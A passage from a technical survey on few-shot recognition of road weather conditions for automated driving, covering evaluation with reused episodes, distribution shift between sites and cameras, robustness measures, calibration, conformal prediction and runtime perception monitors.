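The usual confidence interval can also be too narrow for the mean itself. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, trace this to episodes that reuse the same images. Their texture dataset has 840 test images, and a 5-way episode with five support and 15 query images per class uses 100 of them. Over 600 episodes, each image appears about 71 times on average. The resulting interval accounts for variation between episodes drawn from those 840 images, but not for the variation that new photographs of textures would add.

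They compared this with drawing episodes until the images ran out, using each image only once. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings:

| Dataset | Test images | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.6% ± 0.5 | 84.0% ± 4.5 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8% ± 0.9 | 69.9% ± 5.6 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 83.0% ± 0.9 | 77.0% ± 0.9 |
| Drawings | 7.7 million | 75.8% ± 0.7 | 75.5% ± 0.4 |

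On the texture dataset, the confidence interval is nearly nine times as wide when episodes don't reuse images. This problem disappears in very large datasets, which provide more than 600 episodes without repeating an image. Data for rare road conditions will usually be closer in size to the texture dataset. An engineer with 40 fog images can draw thousands of episodes from them and report a narrow interval, but the result still depends on those 40 images.

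Wide intervals make methods hard to compare, so Lafargue and colleagues recommend paired tests. Both methods run on the same episodes, and the test analyses the difference in accuracy, A − B, within each one:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

An episode that is hard for one method is often hard for the other, so their accuracies are positively correlated and the difference between them varies less than if they were unrelated. On traffic signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If each had a standard deviation of ten points, the standard deviation of their difference would be 8.1 points, compared with 14.1 if they were unrelated. Without reusing images, Lafargue and colleagues could tell which method was better in 57 of 135 direct comparisons and in 94 paired ones.

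In one traffic-sign comparison, a fine-tuned DINO encoder (an early predecessor of DINOv3) was significantly better than CLIP with class prototypes when images were reused, but the paired test without reuse favoured CLIP. Interval width alone cannot explain this reversal. The fine-tuned DINO's accuracy fell from 84.2% with reuse to 74.9% without it, probably because using each image only once also changed the mix of classes.

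### Three support sets for vision-language models

The experiments above used standard image benchmarks and mostly older encoders. Recent tests of vision-language models usually draw far fewer support sets. *LE-GDA* averages over three sets for each number of images on the 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues used for CoOp. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses three random seeds to choose support sets, and confirms that they select the same images as in earlier papers. Using the same sets makes methods easier to compare, but it leaves many published results dependent on the same few draws. If one support set in ten gave unacceptable accuracy, three random draws would include no such set 73% of the time.

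Runs with three different seeds may not use three different support sets. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026), the seed can affect the choice of images, the initial prompt, the training order and the random changes to images, depending on what the software has stored from earlier runs. The standard deviation across such runs may therefore reflect the randomness of training more than the effect of which examples were chosen.

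Scores can also vary widely with the random seed. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* retrained a few-shot object detector with three seeds. Across eight datasets, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. The paper advises treating differences below about one point as ties.

The order of examples in a prompt also matters. In *Order Matters* (2025), which tested language models on text tasks, choosing different examples gave an average standard deviation of 2.3 points, and reordering the same examples gave 2.0. If large multimodal models behave similarly with road images, an engineer who has chosen a support set still needs to test it in several orders.

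The closest evidence from driving is about predicting where drivers look. *FSDAM* (2025) trained a vision-language model on 90 pairs of dashcam frames and measured how well its predictions correlated with recorded gaze. Three seeds gave correlations of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.61, and the paper concludes that the model is not sensitive to the choice of examples. Three draws are too few to support this, and another experiment in the paper suggests that the choice does matter. Frames selected around sharp shifts in gaze gave a correlation of 0.60 ± 0.01, compared with 0.54 ± 0.03 for random frames.

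### Choosing which images to label

Careful selection can be worth more than extra labels. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) compared ways of choosing examples for a vision-language object detector on nuImages, a collection of driving images. The scores are average precision, which combines precision and recall over different thresholds:

| Examples per class | All classes | Rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 2.3 |
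| 5, random | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| 10, random | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| 5, chosen by held-out accuracy | 18.3 | 5.6 |
| 5, chosen for large objects | 16.9 | 3.5 |

Training on five well-chosen examples gave better results than training on ten random ones. But to choose them, the experimenters trained on several candidate sets and, for each class, kept the set that scored best on other labelled images. An engineer would have to label those images too, which cancels much of the reduction in labelling work. Choosing sets with large objects avoids the trial training and slightly improved the overall score, but it lowered the score on the rarest classes, which is a serious drawback for recognising rare conditions.

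Active learning starts from unlabelled images instead. The model selects the images whose labels are likely to improve it most, an annotator labels them, and the cycle repeats. *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes a version for models such as CLIP, in which the number of images selected per cycle equals the number of classes. In medical imaging, *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) reports that a learned selection rule beat the alternatives at every support-set size, and attributes the gain to choosing images that complement one another. For fog, that might mean choosing one image from a motorway at dawn and another from a village at night.

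### Reporting the spread

*ShellfishNet* is a good model for reporting these effects. It tests every encoder with the same 90 support sets and the same 3,958 test images, and reports the standard deviation across sets. Since the classes and test images stay fixed, the spread comes from the choice of support images. A report on a road-condition recogniser could use this design and add the average accuracy on the ten worst sets, along with the recall for each condition, since a recogniser can have high overall accuracy and still miss some conditions.

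The report also needs to describe how the engineer chose the examples, including whether they came from one drive or many, and which labelled images were used to choose the training settings. *LE-GDA* notes that an earlier program chose a setting using the same 50,000 ImageNet images it then used to measure accuracy, which can make a method look more accurate than it is.

Once an engineer has chosen the final support set, they can test the recogniser built from it directly instead of relying on the average or worst accuracy over 500 episodes. But this requires labelled test images of every condition, and a reliable test may need far more images than the support set contains.

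## What happens when conditions differ from those in the examples?

Even the worst support sets described so far came from the same collections as the query images. In use, support and query images usually come from different places. An engineer might label five fog images from one test track in November, then install the recogniser in cars that drive on other roads, in other months and with other cameras. Labelling more images from the track improves recognition there but may help little on other roads.

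### Five kinds of shift

A recogniser may encounter a new place, camera or season, a change in how often each condition occurs, or a condition that nobody listed. A new place changes the background, so that fog hides a row of houses instead of a pine forest. A new camera changes the colours, sharpness and viewing angle of every image. The same camera can also change, for example when its lens blurs, which *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) lists among the shifts in driving. A new season changes the height of the sun and the look of the roadside.

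Benchmarks often mix these shifts. For its "cross-camera" test, *Bridge* (2026), a study of object detection under shift, trains a detector on the Cityscapes driving dataset and evaluates it on another, BDD100K. But Cityscapes shows mostly German streets and BDD100K shows American ones, so a drop in accuracy could come from the change in location as well as the change in camera.

A change in how often each condition occurs causes errors even if every image looks familiar. Suppose a support set has equal numbers of fog and clear images, and the recogniser gives a new image an 80% probability of fog, or odds of 4 to 1. Those odds apply only if fog is as common as clear air. On a route where one image in 200 shows fog, the odds fall to 4 × 1/199, so the probability of fog is only about 2%. An engineer can make this correction without new images, but has to know how common fog is on the route.

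How often a cue misleads can also change which model is best. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, predict a model's error from its error on ordinary questions plus the extra error that a misleading cue causes, multiplied by how often the cue misleads. For example, wet asphalt is a misleading cue for rain after the rain has stopped. Suppose model A is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and 45% of misleading ones, and model B on 10% and 20%. Model A is better only when fewer than one image in six is misleading. On two collections of everyday photographs where most questions were misleading, choosing models by this rule cut the error from 30.4% to 18.8%, but it did not help on a third collection. The rule also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the new setting, far more than a small support set contains.

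When a system encounters a condition that is not among its labels, it faces what Li and colleagues call an open-set problem. This happened when a prototypical network labelled a dust storm "clear". More images of fog and clear air would not have helped, because the network had no label for dust storms.

### Why more examples from one site do not cure a shift

A simple calculation shows the limit. Take one of the numbers in the embedding, and let μ be its true average over fog images on the roads where the car will drive. On the test track, the average is μ + δ, where δ is the shift, and individual images vary around it with variance s². If c is the average of K independent images from the track, its expected squared error is

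E[(c − μ)²] = s²/K + δ²

The first term comes from having few images and shrinks as K grows. The second doesn't depend on K at all. With a variance of 4 and a squared shift of 1, the error is:

| Images per class (K) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From having few images (4/K) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| From the shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The first few labeled images help a lot, but going from 16 to 64 per class reduces the error by only 0.19. No number of images from the track brings the error below 1.

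The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. If every pair of frames has a correlation r, K frames are equivalent to only K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent images. With a correlation of 0.95, 64 frames from one drive are equivalent to 1.05 independent images, and the total error is 4.8 instead of 1.06. An engineer who labels a minute of video therefore has little more than one independent example, however many frames are in the support set.

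The harm caused by a shift in the embeddings depends on its direction. In the earlier example, the fog prototype was at (2, 3), the clear one was at (5, 1), and a foggy query at (3, 2) had a fog probability of 0.95. If a new camera shifts every embedding by (1, 0), the query moves to (4, 2) and its fog probability falls to 0.05. A much larger shift of (2, 3) leaves the probability at 0.95 because it is parallel to the boundary between the classes.

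### Small training sets tested at new sites

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured how models trained on small datasets cope with real shifts. They used three collections:

- For ImageNet, they trained on 1, 5 or about 13 images for each of 1,000 classes. They tested on five other collections, which include sketches, paintings and objects seen from unusual angles.
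- iWildCam has photographs of 182 animal species from automatic wildlife cameras. They trained on 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 images and tested on cameras that were not in the training data.
- Camelyon has tissue scans with and without tumours. They trained on 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 images and tested on scans from other hospitals.

Most of these subsets are far larger than a typical support set, and none shows roads. The wildlife camera images are the closest to driving because they combine new places with new cameras. The table gives average accuracy over the three training sizes for encoders of the same design. MSN and DINO learned from ImageNet pictures without labels.

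| Encoder | ImageNet: same source | ImageNet: shifted | iWildCam: same cameras | iWildCam: new cameras | Camelyon: same hospitals | Camelyon: new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text only | 67.9% | 57.4% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | 50.8% | 27.5% | 23.8% | 19.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| MSN, trained classifier | 61.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
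| DINO, trained classifier | 56.7% | 22.0% | 27.4% | 19.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% |

No encoder was best on every dataset. On ImageNet, CLIP with text alone was far ahead, and training a classifier on a few images per class halved its accuracy on the shifted collections. On tissue scans, text-only CLIP was close to chance, and DINO beat CLIP's trained classifier by seven points at new hospitals. On wildlife, DINO led CLIP by less than a point at new cameras. The best type of classifier also varied. With a smaller MSN encoder, a cosine classifier was six points better than an ordinary linear one at new hospitals but five points worse at new wildlife cameras.

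More training images from the same sources did not always help. A classifier trained on frozen DINO embeddings was 86.4% accurate at new hospitals after training on 3,000 images, 83.9% after 15,000 and 82.7% after 30,000. It probably learned more about the old hospitals' scans and less about tumours in general. On iWildCam, by contrast, accuracy at new cameras rose from 13.8% to 23.8% as the training set grew. But the smallest iWildCam subset had only one image for some species, so more images could still help a lot with those.

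### Effective and relative robustness

A high accuracy at a new site may only mean that a model is better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced two measures to separate robustness from general accuracy, and Singh and colleagues use both. The first step is to fit a curve to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy under shift from the accuracy x on familiar data:

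β(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · logit(x) + b))), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Effective robustness is the accuracy above that prediction, and relative robustness is the gain over a reference model without the change under test:

effective robustness = A_shifted − β(A_familiar)

relative robustness = A_shifted − A_shifted of the reference model

On ImageNet, the fitted values are w = 0.825 and b = −1.609. Text-only CLIP scored 67.9% on familiar images, for which the curve predicts 27.1% under shift. It reached 57.4%, so its effective robustness is 30.3 points. The reference model, MSN trained on one image per class, reached 18.7% under shift, so CLIP's relative robustness is 38.7 points.

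A model needs to do well on both effective and relative robustness. On iWildCam, text-only CLIP has an effective robustness of 8.5 points, but only because it classifies 9.7% of familiar images correctly, and the curve predicts very low accuracy on unfamiliar images for such a model. Its relative robustness is −4.4 points compared with MSN trained on 12,973 images.

Singh and colleagues then tested methods that other researchers had developed to improve robustness with plenty of data. One, LP-FT, trains a classifier first and then all the weights. Another, WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. With a DINO encoder on Camelyon, they changed accuracy at new hospitals as follows:

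| Training images | 3,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | All 302,436 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | −1.0 | −4.4 | −2.5 | +8.6 |
| WiSE-FT | −0.7 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +10.1 |

Both methods helped with the full dataset but did slight harm with every smaller one. So an engineer can't assume that a method that made a large weather classifier more robust will do the same for a few-shot one.

Testing at the old site may not reveal how much models will differ at a new one. When Singh and colleagues applied LP-FT to CLIP with 3,000 tissue images, the scores from two runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points at the old hospitals and 6.6 at the new ones. Two runs give only a rough estimate of this spread.

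### Few-shot learning across domains and sites

Cross-domain few-shot benchmarks pose an easier problem, because the support images come from the new domain. In an early example, Chen and colleagues' 2019 bird test, simple transfer learning beat meta-learning. Singh and colleagues report that a broader benchmark in 2020 confirmed this for larger shifts, and that later work mostly pre-trained an encoder without labels and fine-tuned it on the new examples.

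*A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) reports that fine-tuning large pre-trained models is still the leading approach for object detection. In *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (2026), one team trained a detector on 60 images from a new domain, ten for each of six classes. Mean average precision rose from 9.1 to 36.1 after about half an hour of training on one graphics card. On another domain, the team raised the score from 11.2 to 23.4 without any examples by rewriting the text prompts.

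Perimeter security is a closer parallel to a recogniser that moves between sites. Its sensors detect intruders from vibrations in a fibre-optic cable, and the same climbing movement produces different signals on a fence and on a wall. In *Statistically-Guided Dual-Domain Meta-Learning*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several meta-learning methods on all but one site and tested them on the remaining one, without using that site's labels to adapt them.

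On a dataset with two sites and four kinds of event, a prototypical network was 32.7% accurate with one example per class and 30.8% accurate with ten, while guessing gives 25%. The calculation above predicts this lack of improvement when a large shift dominates the error, but an encoder that fails to separate the events would produce it too. The network recognised only 4.6% of attempts to smash the barrier.

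He and colleagues' own method keeps up to three prototypes per class and weights them differently for each query. It raised accuracy to 58.7% with one example and 63.7% with ten. But results on their second dataset varied by site, with an F1 of 95.0% on a net, 81.8% on a railing and 51.8% on a wall. The plain prototypical network did slightly better on the wall, at 54.7%. He and colleagues report that their average improvement is highly significant over 1,000 episodes, but those episodes come from two or three sites, so they give little idea of how the method would perform at a new site.

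### Night, rain and snow

Direct evidence on road weather is scarcer. *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (2026) notes that most research on driving in bad weather concerns finding or outlining objects, and that many weather datasets have no street views or use synthetic images. Synthetic fog is a doubtful substitute for real fog. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including simulated fog and snow, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

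Errors also concentrate in particular conditions, as ContextVLM's did at dusk. When Yang and colleagues tested a vision-language model on highway cameras, it recognised every snowy scene and over 90% of clear ones, but labelled some rainy scenes as clear when the rain was hard to see. A system that must stop in rain would miss the rain in those scenes.

An image may not contain enough information to identify the operating conditions. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) used a driving simulator to produce two almost identical images from very different weather settings. More labelled images cannot separate such cases, so the car would need another sensor or a sequence of images.

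A fair test keeps whole sites out of the support set. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) evaluates its classifier at roadside camera sites in New York State that were not in its training data. An engineer with few labelled images can do the same by leaving out one site at a time and testing on it.

### Support images from several sites

The cheapest remedy is to spread the same number of labels over more places. Suppose each site has its own random offset from the overall average, with variance v. With m sites and n independent images from each, the expected squared error at a new site is

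v + v/m + s²/(mn)

The first term is the new site's own offset, which no image from elsewhere can remove. To match the earlier example, where the squared shift between two sites was 1, v must be 0.5:

| Support images per class | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 16 from one site | 1.25 |
| 64 from one site | 1.06 |
| 16 from four sites | 0.88 |
| 16 from sixteen sites | 0.78 |

Sixteen images from four sites give a smaller error than 64 from one. This fits Taori and colleagues' main finding that training on larger and more diverse data was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts. Diversity seems to matter more than volume, since some models trained on 100 times as much data as the others were no more robust. However, collecting fog images at four sites requires travelling to each one when it is foggy.

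### Averaging old and new weights

Fine-tuning on a few images from one site can damage what the encoder learned in pre-training. WiSE-FT limits this by mixing the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, each set of weights counts equally. The method needs no further training or labels, and the final model is no slower. On iWildCam, Singh and colleagues compared it with LP-FT, using CLIP for both:

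| Training images | 1,370 | 12,973 | 25,931 | All 129,809 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT, new cameras | 19.9% | 23.9% | 29.8% | 33.9% |
| WiSE-FT, new cameras | 22.9% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 44.9% |

With the two smaller subsets, WiSE-FT and LP-FT were about equally accurate at the old cameras, so WiSE-FT gained accuracy at new places without losing much at the old ones. Part of the gain may be because WiSE-FT starts from CLIP's text-based classifier and LP-FT does not.

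Singh and colleagues conclude that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that improved robustness on all three collections at every training size. On Camelyon, though, they chose α = 1, which uses only the fine-tuned weights, without averaging. Average accuracy at new hospitals for the small subsets was 60.0% with α = 0.5 and 87.7% with α = 1. CLIP's original weights contained almost no useful information about tumours, so mixing them in lowered accuracy. Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice for fog or snow, which vision-language models already recognise fairly well, but a poor one for any condition on which the untuned model performs close to chance.

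### Adapting on unlabelled images

A car collects many unlabelled images in a new place. Many adaptation methods have the model label these images and then train on those labels, called pseudo-labels. *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) warns that pseudo-labels are unreliable when conditions shift and can mislead the adaptation. In the earlier example, the model gave a foggy image from the new camera a 95% probability of being clear, and training on that label would reinforce the error.

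*VLOD-TTA* (2025) adapts vision-language object detectors to unlabelled test images. Its gains on driving scenes were modest, and smaller than on drawings and paintings. One of the existing methods in the comparison did worse on the driving dataset BDD100K than the same detector without adaptation. The paper suggests that the cause is crowded scenes with many small objects. If so, weather recognition might be less affected, because it depends on the whole image.

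*ClearVision* (2025) gives a more encouraging result for weather. It enhances night images from traffic cameras with CycleGAN, which learns to translate images between styles without matched pairs. An extra term in the training loss preserves the weather, so that the translation doesn't remove the rain along with the darkness. Accuracy at night rose from 67.0% to 85.9%.

### Labelling a few images on arrival

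Images from the new site have no shift relative to it, so in the first calculation the error from K such images is 4/K. Four of them give an error of 1.00, slightly lower than the error from 64 images from the test track. Local examples greatly improved both V-STRONG, which used ten samples from the new hills, and the detector trained on 60 local images. When an engineer can get local examples, they are probably the best use of a small labelling budget.

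The operating conditions of most interest are usually absent when a team arrives somewhere new. In July, for example, the team can label clear roads and perhaps rain, but not snow. The clear images may still help with the missing conditions if the shift affects all conditions equally. Suppose the clear images from a new camera average (6, 1) instead of (5, 1). The engineer can then move the fog prototype by the same amount, from (2, 3) to (3, 3), and the foggy query at (4, 2) again gets a fog probability of 0.95. This correction is plausible if the new camera changes the colours of every image in the same way. It is less likely to work for a new background, because fog hides much of the change.

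## Can the recogniser tell when it may be wrong?

Engineers cannot prepare for every new place, camera or season, so a car also needs a warning when the recogniser's answer is unreliable. The recogniser's confidence scores can fail to provide this warning. ContextVLM, for example, was highly confident in many of its wrong answers at dusk. Engineers can correct the confidence scores, have the recogniser output a set of possible conditions instead of one, or add a separate component that checks its inputs and outputs.

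### Calibration

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of any mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort the N test answers into bins by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin Bₘ with its average confidence, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, write this as

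ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a recogniser gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Many papers multiply the ECE by 100 and would report 5.

A low ECE can hide a dangerous class, because overconfidence on one class and underconfidence on the others cancel out within a bin. In this invented test, every answer has a confidence of 0.95:

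| True condition | Images | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All others | 980 | 945 | 96.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although the recogniser misclassifies three-quarters of the dust images. Measuring calibration separately for each condition would reveal the problem, but the engineer would need enough labelled dust images.

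### How tuning on a few images changes confidence

Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned prompts on 16 images per class and measured calibration on both the tuned classes and the others. The table gives ECE multiplied by 100, and the scenes are those of SUN397:

| | 11 datasets: tuned classes | 11 datasets: other classes | Scenes: tuned classes | Scenes: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 | 1.59 | 3.48 |
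| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 | 8.11 | 13.70 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 2.96 | 9.45 | 2.01 | 6.93 |
| CoOp with their method | 2.93 | 4.79 | 1.22 | 3.08 |

CoOp's confidence was generally too low on the classes it was tuned on and too high on the others. For an engineer who has tuned it on fog and rain, overconfidence on dust or snow is the more dangerous error.

Temperature scaling adjusts the softmax temperature after training, using extra labelled images, and does not change which class ranks first. A single temperature cannot raise confidence on the tuned classes and lower it on the others, which may be why it corrected mainly the tuned classes here. Sharifdeen and colleagues instead change the training loss. One added term keeps the correct class ahead of the others by a large and consistent margin, and another keeps the average and spread of the text embeddings close to those of untuned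 CLIP.

The effect of tuning on calibration depends on the method. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) compared nine tuning methods on ten datasets. On classes not used in tuning, CoOp had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), at 12.63, but at least three of the nine methods had a lower ECE than untuned CLIP. With more tuning examples, calibration improved on the tuned classes but worsened on the others.

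Ahamed and colleagues attribute the low confidence on tuned classes to text embeddings that move too close together. If θ is the angle between the embeddings of classes j and k, and τ is CLIP's temperature, their probabilities satisfy

|log(pⱼ/pₖ)| ≤ (2/τ) sin(θ/2)

With τ = 0.01 and an angle of 1°, the limit is 1.75, so confidence in a choice between two classes can't exceed 85%. At 20° the limit is about 35, which is too high to matter in practice. The limit therefore explains low confidence only if tuning makes two embeddings almost coincide. Their remedy pushes the class embeddings apart during training and penalises moving them away from the untuned ones. It reduced CoOp's ECE on the other classes from 12.63 to 4.75, though they warn that the benefit may shrink with only one image per class.

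Tuning does not always harm calibration under distribution shift. Ahamed and colleagues also tested MaPLe, which tunes prompts for both of CLIP's encoders, on five variants of ImageNet. Its average ECE was 3.00 on tuned classes and 2.90 on the others, compared with about 4 for untuned CLIP. They report this test only for MaPLe, so it doesn't show how CoOp would behave.

Adapting to unlabelled images, in contrast, made calibration much worse. Jiang and colleagues tested five methods that adapt CLIP in this way during use. On four variants of ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 57.2% to between 58.5% and 64.1%, but ECE rose from 4.97 to between 10.93 and 28.47. On the variant with the most difficult photographs, four of the methods left the top answer unchanged for 61–90% of images but raised the average confidence on those images by 9 to 30 percentage points, even though the unchanged answers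 were no more likely to be right.

Jiang and colleagues correct this by raising the temperature for each affected image until the model's probabilities are as spread out as they were before adaptation. This lowered ECE to between 5.59 and 8.19. The correction can increase ECE when the untuned model was underconfident, as it did on one collection of everyday objects, where one method's ECE rose from 1.69 to 5.38.

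None of these calibration results comes from road data, so engineers would have to measure calibration again on their own recordings.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability the engineer chooses in advance, such as 95%. It works even if the recogniser is poorly calibrated, but it needs a calibration set of labelled images not used for training.

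For each of the n calibration images, the engineer computes a score that is high when the recogniser does badly, such as sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ. For a target probability of 1 − α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new image x contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold:

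C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

Suppose q is 0.93, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7%. If the recogniser gives an image a 60% probability of fog, 30% of rain, 8% of clear weather and 2% of snow, the set is {fog, rain, clear}. A car that must avoid fog can treat any set containing fog as a possible ODD exit. But if most sets contain fog, the car will rarely be able to drive itself.

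For a target of 95%, the engineer needs at least 19 calibration images. With fewer, k is larger than n, so only the set of all labels meets the guarantee. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one unusual image can determine it.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the engineer has only one. With 19 images, the probability that true coverage (the share of new images whose set contains the true label) is below c is c¹⁹. This equals 10% when c is about 0.886:

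| Calibration images | Average coverage | One calibration set in ten gives coverage below |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 88.6% |
| 99 | 95% | 92.1% |
| 999 | 95% | 94.1% |

Coverage is also an average over conditions. If one image in 20 shows fog, the sets could omit fog every time and still contain the true label for 95% of images. A separate threshold for each condition prevents this, but requires 19 calibration images per condition, in addition to the training images. Five conditions would need 95, far more than a typical support set contains.

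Some versions of conformal prediction reuse the support images. Full conformal prediction adds the query image to the support set under each possible label in turn, refits the recogniser, and keeps the labels under which the query fits about as well as the others. Prototypical networks suit this approach because refitting them only requires recalculating an average. However, a 95% target requires at least 19 images, because with fewer than 20 scores, including the query's, every rank has a probability above 5%. A leave-one-out version scores each support image with a recogniser trained on the rest, but with a 95% target its usual worst-case guarantee is only 90%. An engineer could also calibrate on many earlier recognition tasks that have plenty of labels. Coverage would then hold on average over similar tasks, but could be lower for a particular task such as recognising fog.

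These guarantees assume that calibration and query images come from the same source, so none of them holds under an arbitrary distribution shift. In the earlier example, a new camera cut the fog probability of a foggy image from 0.95 to 0.05. With q at 0.93, the set would then contain only clear weather. Nineteen frames from one drive also don't support a guarantee for another drive. One image from each of 19 randomly chosen sites would support a guarantee for a new site from the same population. Even then, the set cannot contain a condition that is missing from the list of labels.

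### What a runtime monitor can check

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system can trust its perception of the current input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign recogniser built for Europe to illustrate what a monitor might look for. A Chinese sign is outside the recogniser's operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training pictures. The model may also fail to learn a particular sign because of the training settings its developers chose.

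*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate monitor for each problem. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, often with fixed rules and extra sensors. An out-of-distribution monitor detects inputs unlike the training data. A model-error monitor checks the model's internal values or outputs for signs of a mistake. Unfamiliar input and model error need separate checks because a model can make mistakes on familiar images and can also be right about an unfamiliar one.

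They tried all three on a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 images of 79 others. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits for a normal approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and the variety of pixel values, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-error monitor compared values from the detector's last layer with those from its correct detections in training. The table gives shares of all test images:

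| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The model-error monitor was the most selective, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The ODD monitor was hardly better than chance at catching errors, but its main purpose is to enforce the ODD.

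Dario and colleagues then added blur, noise, fog or excess brightness to the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, which was reasonable at that error rate. The model-error monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor depends on the detector, so whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs the monitor. It also examines only the runways that the detector reports, so it may have nothing to check when the detector misses a runway.

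In the heaviest simulated fog, the detector was still right on 70.7% of images, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95% of all images. Those rejections were correct under the written operational design domain (ODD), which excludes fog. The separate ODD monitor could not detect the fog because it had no weather information, which a few-shot weather recogniser could provide.

### A monitor with readable rules

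Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that predicts from the operating conditions when an object detector will miss something. It uses fuzzy rules, in which an image can belong to a group of conditions to varying degrees. The monitor learned ten groups from BDD100K driving images, based on weather, type of scene, time of day and image quality. Two groups predicted unreliable detection. The typical image in one of them was a dark, low-contrast view of a city street on a clear night. Engineers can read these rules and exclude such conditions from the ODD.

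The monitor was much less useful for catching errors during operation. The table again gives shares of all images, and the random monitor accepts or rejects each image by chance:

| Type of error | Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed object | Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Any missed object | Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
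| Hazardous miss | Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Hazardous miss | Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms because it rejected only about 3% of images. About 55% of the rejected images contained an error, compared with 41% of all images, so its rejections were somewhat better than chance. But it caught none of the hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooks a stopped car ahead. Although this result is imprecise because there were only about 11 such misses, it doesn't support the abstract's claim that the monitor increased safety more than its competitors did.

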